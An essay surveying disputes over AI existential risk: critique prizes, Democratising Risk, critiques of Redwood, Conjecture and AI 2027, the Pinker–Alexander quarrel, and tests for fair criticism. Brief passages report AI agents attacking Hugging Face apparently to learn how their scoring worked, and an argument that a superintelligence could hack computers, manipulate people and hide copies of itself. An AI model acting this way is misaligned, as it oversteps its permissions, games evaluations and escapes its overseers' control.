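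Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared the top prize for an argument about interest rates. People who expect to be much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save. If investors expected either, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise long-term interest rates. Inflation-adjusted rates were low, so investors apparently didn't expect AI to transform the world soon. The argument depends on investors' foresight, but its evidence comes from people who never chose to study AI risk. Quintin Pope, the other top winner, argued that humanity's rapid rise is weak evidence about AI, for reasons similar to those Barnett and his co-authors later gave in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

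Bates won again, this time for arguing that if nobody knows how likely each step towards catastrophe is, a few pessimistic combinations of estimates can make the average risk high even though most combinations give a low one.

These prizes are good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to reward people for disagreeing with it, but poor evidence that it changed its mind. Open Philanthropy chose the judges, and they could have admired an essay without being persuaded by it. Its spending on AI safety continued to grow, as one would expect if the essays had changed little, but a funder that lowered its estimate of the risk from 10% to 3% could also have good reasons to spend more.

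### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential-risk researchers, published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of transforming humanity through technology with the view that the number of happy people in the far future matters more than almost anything else. Researchers who held this view defined an existential catastrophe partly as a failure to reach that future. Cremer and Kemp objected that a small, unrepresentative group was making this choice for everyone, and that its fears could justify dangerous policies such as mass surveillance. They wanted the field to use a wider range of methods and give the public more say.

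In a post on the EA Forum, Cremer described how people had reacted to drafts of the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many had argued with it carefully and improved it. Others had accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship, and some had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether that fear was justified, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

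Two grantmakers replied publicly. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the criticism wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Karnofsky agreed. He said he was glad they had published and that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

The accounts are compatible, because senior researchers can discourage criticism when they wrongly think a funder would mind, and the funder may never hear about it. Later critics could learn something useful from the two replies, but the replies couldn't undo the pressure the authors described or make anyone less dependent on the same few donors. Cremer also wanted structural reforms, such as splitting up the large funding bodies. In January 2023, after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, she complained in Vox that the movement's leaders had done little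 with her proposals.

### Omega on Redwood and Conjecture

In spring 2023, two people calling themselves Omega began a series on AI safety groups that had received more than $10 million a year. One was a technical researcher with over four years' experience, and the other was a member of the effective altruism community. They said they would rather have signed their names but thought it professionally unwise.

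Their first subject was Redwood Research. They thought it had too few senior machine-learning researchers, engaged too little with the wider research community and had produced little given its funding of about $21 million. They also reported problems with its working culture, and suggested that its close ties to Open Philanthropy might explain why it had received so much money so early.

Redwood sent corrections to a draft, for which Omega thanked it, and also replied after publication. Part of the complaint about research was hard to dispute, because Redwood had already admitted a large failure. Its first big project had tried to train a language model never to continue a story with somebody getting hurt. In September 2022, Redwood's researchers wrote that they had fallen well short of this and still found failures when they sampled the model's output at random.

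By the end of 2023, Redwood had moved to its current work on using untrustworthy AI systems safely. Omega's anonymous criticism may have had little to do with this, since the failure of Redwood's earlier project was already a reason to try another. Redwood also kept its main funder after the criticism, and received its largest grant from that funder in 2025.

That June, Omega published its second critique, of Conjecture, a London company that did safety research with investors' money. Omega criticised the quality of Conjecture's research and its rapid growth, and saw no clear plan for what the company would do when profit and safety conflicted. Omega also questioned whether its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was trustworthy. Conjecture disputed Omega's account in its reply.

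Anonymity weakened some of these claims much less than others. Any reader can look up an organisation's publications and judge whether they are worth $21 million, but has to trust an anonymous writer when a complaint about someone's character rests on private conversations.

### titotal on "AI 2027"

The critic titotal, who later caught the Forecasting Research Institute's mistake about its panel, examined the forecast behind *AI 2027* in June 2025. The forecast relied partly on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has been doubling regularly, and one version of the forecast's model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

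titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of the evidence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, for example, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 months.

In the model, each doubling takes less time than the last, so an AI 10 doublings away from matching the best programmers gets there in about 29 months. An AI that started out a million times worse would need about 20 more doublings but would arrive only 14 months later, compared with 90 months later if every doubling took the same time. titotal found little justification for giving so much weight to a curve with this property. The authors had also circulated a graph with a curve that their model didn't produce.

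Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded several errors and corrected the published explanation, but he defended the idea that progress will accelerate. Moving from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. And an AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. This is a good reason to expect an eventual bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right figure.

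In December 2025, Lifland and his colleagues published a new model, which predicted that AI would fully automate programming about three years later than the old one had. The date moved mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, an assumption titotal had also questioned. This is the clearest of these cases of a forecast changing after criticism, though the team also had new data. It probably helped that titotal had criticised equations the team had published, and that nobody's job or grant depended on the answer.

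### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker has argued against AI doomsday scenarios since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The early replies were friendly. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), Zach Freitas-Groff argued that safety researchers agreed with most of Pinker's outlook and thought the chance of disaster was small, and that "doom-mongering" was the last thing they wanted. Émile Torres, now a fierce critic of the movement, wrote a long rebuttal of the book's chapter on existential threats. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now* called the rebuttal excellent but not warm enough, and wanted to invite Pinker onto a podcast.

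On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Pinker on X that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates a spectator sport that rewards quick put-downs, and thought people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on an audience's vote. Alexander agreed in his reply that live debates are bad for finding the truth. A better method for the two of them would have been the Forecasting Research Institute's, in which sceptics and worriers looked together for events that would change their minds.

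The first of Pinker's four arguments was that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter's coverage, he also argued that these scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate and imagine a machine pursuing one goal with maniacal persistence. He wanted careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control, because he thought talk of doom did nothing to prevent bioterrorism, cyberattacks or poorly controlled agents.

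Alexander answered the first argument mostly by pointing to what had already happened. Aaronson had recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that in 2022 Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. Alexander had predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and they did. He also cited research in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He mocked the idea that one can't call a machine smarter than a person by citing a joke paper in which Garfinkel and others "prove" that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

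Alexander has the stronger case about the trend, and Pinker admits that he underestimated language models. But that doesn't settle Pinker's point about experiments. A brilliant machine would still need laboratories and time to find out whether a new virus spreads. This would slow it down and give people chances to notice it, but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

The standard answer to the argument about dominance is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine doesn't need to want power for its own sake if power helps with whatever it is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came uncomfortably close to being single-minded machines. Pinker's case for safety engineering is harder to dismiss, because he accepts that the machines could do harm and disputes only what to do about it. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, finds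 that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban.

### The quarrel about motives

Alexander had also accused Pinker of attacking people. He said Pinker had written or repeated claims that people feared AI only because they were male, and that they could not be trusted because they lived "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, that he had mainly contributed arguments, and that calling a scenario preposterous is not an attack on the people who believe it.

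That distinction is sound, but it doesn't cover everything Pinker has written. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a passage in which he said that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was piling one doubtful assumption on another. People can answer that criticism of their reasoning, but the remark about membership only gives readers a group to distrust. His denial also doesn't address the posts by other people that Alexander said he had shared, and sharing a jibe about a group's private lives helps to spread it.

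Alexander had reason to be sensitive about personal attacks in the autumn of 2026. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz described personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety as the main strategy of its opponents. But in Alexander's own letter, he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade a duel, and imagined watching Pinker "squirm" as he heard his own words read aloud. It was fair to judge Pinker's published statements, and Alexander quoted some of them so that readers could check. But wanting to humiliate Pinker adds nothing to the case and gives other sceptics a reason to stay away.

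Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered at much greater length on 23 November. He noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and he dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins quoted. He also pointed out that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. That is misleading, because the forecast was for when AI would reach the necessary abilities. In the passage that Pinker quoted at the top of his essay, the machines don't kill everyone until mid-2030.

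## How can fair criticism be told from scaremongering or manufactured doubt?

People on both sides have published guides to recognising bad arguments, mostly targeting the other side's. A think tank that favours light regulation has listed the signs of a panic. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have described how an industry could manufacture doubt, and have sorted and tested the sceptics' objections. The guides are still useful because readers can apply most of their criteria to either side.

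### The signs of a technopanic

The think tank is the Abundance Institute, which published a report by the newsletter writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt and two policy analysts. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They look for fear appeals, which try to frighten people into agreeing, and for threat inflation, which makes a danger seem larger than it is. They give four signs:

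- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the technology
- calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research or a global authority
- silence about what those controls would cost

They add that calling a reaction a panic doesn't make the technology harmless, and that many critics of AI have argued calmly.

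The last sign is the most useful. For example, the investor Ian Hogarth proposed in 2023 that governments confine work on "God-like AI" to a secure facility he called an island, and make it illegal everywhere else. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues objected that nobody making such proposals had explained how to persuade China to join, a claim anyone can check by reading the proposals.

The sign about sweeping controls is much weaker because it treats a policy preference as evidence of scaremongering, when sweeping controls may be the right response to a large enough danger. The label is also easy to misapply. One of the report's examples of extreme rhetoric is Max Tegmark's remark that a superintelligence would probably wipe people out through competence and mismatched goals, not because it had turned evil. This is the ordinary argument for AI risk and shows none of the four signs.

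Some of the report's evidence is better than its examples. Two researchers interviewed early signers of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. One signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people feared extinction.

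The evidence that panic changed public opinion is less convincing. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 56%. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues consider this perhaps the most insightful survey on the subject, and they call a *New York Times* column about Microsoft's chatbot the turning point in news coverage. But Monmouth published the 2023 result on 15 February, a day before that column and more than a month before the pause letter, so the rhetoric of that spring can't have caused the increase.

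They also recall an early panic about electricity, and argue that restrictions would have done great harm. But New York did impose restrictions in 1889, after overhead wires had killed several people. The city began cutting down dangerous wires, companies moved their lines underground, and New Yorkers still got electric power.

According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, the Abundance Institute has pushed for a federal law to block states from regulating AI products. This doesn't make the four signs wrong, but an organisation that opposes regulation benefits from a checklist that counts wanting strict regulation as hysteria.

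### How an industry manufactures doubt

Seth Baum, who directs a research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was worried about the opposite problem and published two papers on it in 2018. Baum explained in *October Newsletter* that the first sets out the problem and the second discusses solutions.

Tobacco companies manufactured doubt from the 1950s onwards, aiming it at officials and the public rather than scientists, and fossil fuel and industrial chemical companies later copied them. Baum asked whether AI companies might use doubts about superintelligence in the same way. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, but he accepted that one statement can serve both.

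He thought doubt about AI could be unusually effective because the people who understand the technology best are the ones building it, as if tobacco growers had done the research on cancer. Many AI researchers also remember earlier periods when inflated promises led to funding cuts, so they distrust grand claims even without encouragement from industry. Nobody can settle the question with a decisive experiment, because the machine doesn't exist. And some of the companies involved, such as Google and Facebook, influence much of what people read.

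In 2018 Baum found only hints of such a campaign. One sceptic, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, had published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but then apologised. Baum observed that character attacks in the most heated campaigns of this kind are not followed by apologies.

Industry now puts far more money into the argument, including through the political committee Leading the Future, but spending money to promote an opinion is not the same as manufacturing doubt. The tobacco companies were exposed by the difference between what they knew and what they told the public. Similarly, ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed that the climate was warming while its publicity cast doubt on it. Showing the same about an AI company would require documents in which executives who dismiss the danger in public take it seriously in private. A campaigner who warned of the risk in public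 but privately thought it was tiny would be scaremongering.

Without such documents, people can too easily read any statement as a tactic. Baum expected some companies to deny the danger of superintelligence to avoid regulation, and others to express concern about it to look responsible, as oil companies do when they advertise their solar panels. On that view, a company would be under suspicion whatever it said about superintelligence.

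Critics of AI-risk organisations make the same kind of accusation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* holds that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work". To judge that claim, a reader needs to know who intended what, and what the evidence is. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter from the online school DeepLearning.AI, is more careful. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, and objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. The letter draws a distinction much like Baum's, but applies it to the people he was less worried about.

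### When is a mistake misinformation?

In his second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum considered what to do about false claims. His main example was Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build an AGI. A survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches.

Correcting a false claim often works badly. In one type of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Baum therefore preferred to prevent false claims, partly by damaging the reputations of people who made them. He cited a trial in which researchers wrote to randomly chosen US state legislators, warning them of the damage a fact-checker could do. Those who got the letters were significantly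 less likely to make false statements. Baum suggested spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", though he warned that such attacks can backfire.

But Baum also counted as misinformation any claim that later turns out to be false. Bostrom fears that an AI could hide its hostile goals until it was too strong to stop, while Ben Goertzel expects that it would reveal them first. At most one of them can be right about any particular system, and by Baum's definition the other is spreading misinformation. In ordinary speech, an honest researcher who turns out to be wrong has not spread misinformation. If sceptics risked their reputations whenever a reasonable position might later prove false, many would keep quiet, and people who worry about AI would hear fewer of the objections they need to answer.

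Baum partly avoided this trap. He asked for extra caution before anyone called a claim about superintelligence misinformation, and mostly kept to the Pinker example because it was clearly false. He also doubted that legal penalties would work. The US government sued nine tobacco companies and two trade groups in 1999 for deceiving the public. The court ruled against them in 2006, and the appeal lasted until 2009. AI would change a great deal during a case that long.

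### Sorting the sceptics

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections to worrying about AI into six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and everything else. The list makes it easy to check whether an objection is new. It includes Karnofsky's point that AI can be just a tool, the reply to Yudkowsky that engineers don't pick minds at random, and Andreessen's argument that a really capable AI wouldn't make stupid mistakes. Yampolskiy also collected insults that sceptics had used, including "AI weenies" and "mendacious FUD".

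He then sorted the sceptics into categories: people with no expertise in AI, experts in the wrong part of it, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who have answered only a weak version of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest. There is no category for someone who is competent, well read and has no conflict of interest but is still unconvinced. Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky at book length, would be hard to place in any of these categories.

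Yampolskiy defined denial of AI risk as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and he looked for that consensus in the AI safety community. People mostly join that community because they are already worried about AI, whereas atmospheric scientists don't have to believe in global warming before entering their field. He accepted "scepticism" as a fair word for doubts about superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker, and reserved "denialism" for people who see no risk even in existing systems. But he classed the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried as bias, even though it is a factual claim that a survey can test.

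### Testing the arguments

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six co-authors tested the sceptics' arguments and paid less attention to their characters. They wrote out three arguments from the press as premises and a conclusion, then asked whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. One was the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They separated three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a supposed effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. They found the claim largely unsupported.

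They called the second one the argument from human frailty:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Swoboda and his co-authors replied that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter. Defending the first premise by counting every accident as a human failing would make it true of every technology, and so uninformative about AI in particular.

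The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop. They would have to build a superintelligence, hand over the resources it needed, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The philosophers thought the first chance was the most promising, but it requires people to recognise what they are about to build and cooperate in not building it. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The philosophers argued that at the later stages a superintelligence could break into computers, manipulate people and hide copies of itself.

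That last reply assumes much of what the sceptic disputes, because a superintelligence defined as far better than people at nearly everything will of course get round their precautions. The sceptic can answer, as Barnett and his co-authors did, that weaker systems will come first.

The method is fair, but the choice of arguments was not neutral. All three are sceptics' arguments, and Swoboda and his co-authors chose them for their popularity, not their strength. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, as the paper's first page states. The paper does criticise both sides for vague language. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had used "existential threats" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and Yoshua Bengio had done the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential".

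### Six tests for either side

These tests draw on the guides above and on earlier work on FUD in computer security. The combination is new, not a published standard, and nobody has measured whether different readers using it would reach the same verdicts.

1. *Is the claim specific enough to check?* Florêncio, Herley and Shostack defined FUD by the lack of this.
2. *Does it state the opponent's view fairly?* Yampolskiy complained of sceptics who attack a straw man, and Swoboda and his co-authors set out each argument before criticising it. A reader on LessWrong suggested a quick check for a sceptic's talk, which was to ask whether the speaker would give it unchanged if Bostrom were in the audience with an hour to prepare a reply.
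3. *Does evidence carry the argument, or motive?* Baum asked people to put analysis before conclusions. The contrast with motive is an addition, to guard against the genetic fallacy.
4. *Are interests disclosed?* Yampolskiy wrote that any ethics panel would flag AI developers' conflicts of interest, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues told readers to ask what motivates extreme forecasts. Asking for disclosure from everyone, as medical journals do, combines the two.
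5. *Is uncertainty stated?* Weiss-Blatt and colleagues warned against sweeping predictions that people make with absolute certainty.
6. *Are errors corrected?* This comes from the Pro-Truth Pledge, which Baum described. People who sign it promise not to spread misinformation and to ask others to retract theirs.

A claim can fail several of these tests and still be true. The tests also set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, which depends on how improbable the claim was to begin with. The table applies the tests to three statements by AI-risk organisations and then to three by critics.

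| Statement | Strongest on | Weakest on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" | Motive | Being specific | It attacks nobody, but it gives no probability or mechanism and relies on its signatures. |
| Aaron Scher of MIRI, 2026: the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" | Being specific | Evidence | Anyone can look up the survey, which asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. |
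| METR and Redwood investigators, 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked | Evidence | Being easy to check | They used the agents' own messages and reached an undramatic conclusion, but outsiders need the same records to confirm it. |
| David Sacks, 2025: Anthropic is "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" | Being specific, in part | Motive and uncertainty | He stated a motive as fact, although Anthropic had endorsed a law that spares start-ups its strictest rules. |
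| Steven Pinker, 2026: estimates of the chance of extinction are "moods with decimal points" | Evidence | Fairness | Nobody has a track record on extinction and wording changes the answers enormously, but people do give reasons for their estimates. |
| titotal, 2025: a curve in the *AI 2027* forecast reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of the evidence | Being specific, and evidence | Disclosure | Anyone can repeat the calculation, but a pseudonym hides whatever interests the critic has. |

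None of the six tests is about tone, because a reader who went by tone would trust Scher's statement over Pinker's. Pinker's phrase is a sneer, but the evidence on forecasting mostly supports the point behind it. Scher misreported what the survey had asked, though he insulted nobody and hedged his number.

The same thing happens with the sides reversed. Scott Alexander's letter to Pinker was scornful, but it had the better evidence about the progress of language models. Titles can mislead too. The title of Newport's *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* seems to dismiss the whole subject, but Newport takes the attack on Hugging Face seriously as an example of the damage he expects soon, which he thinks will be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".
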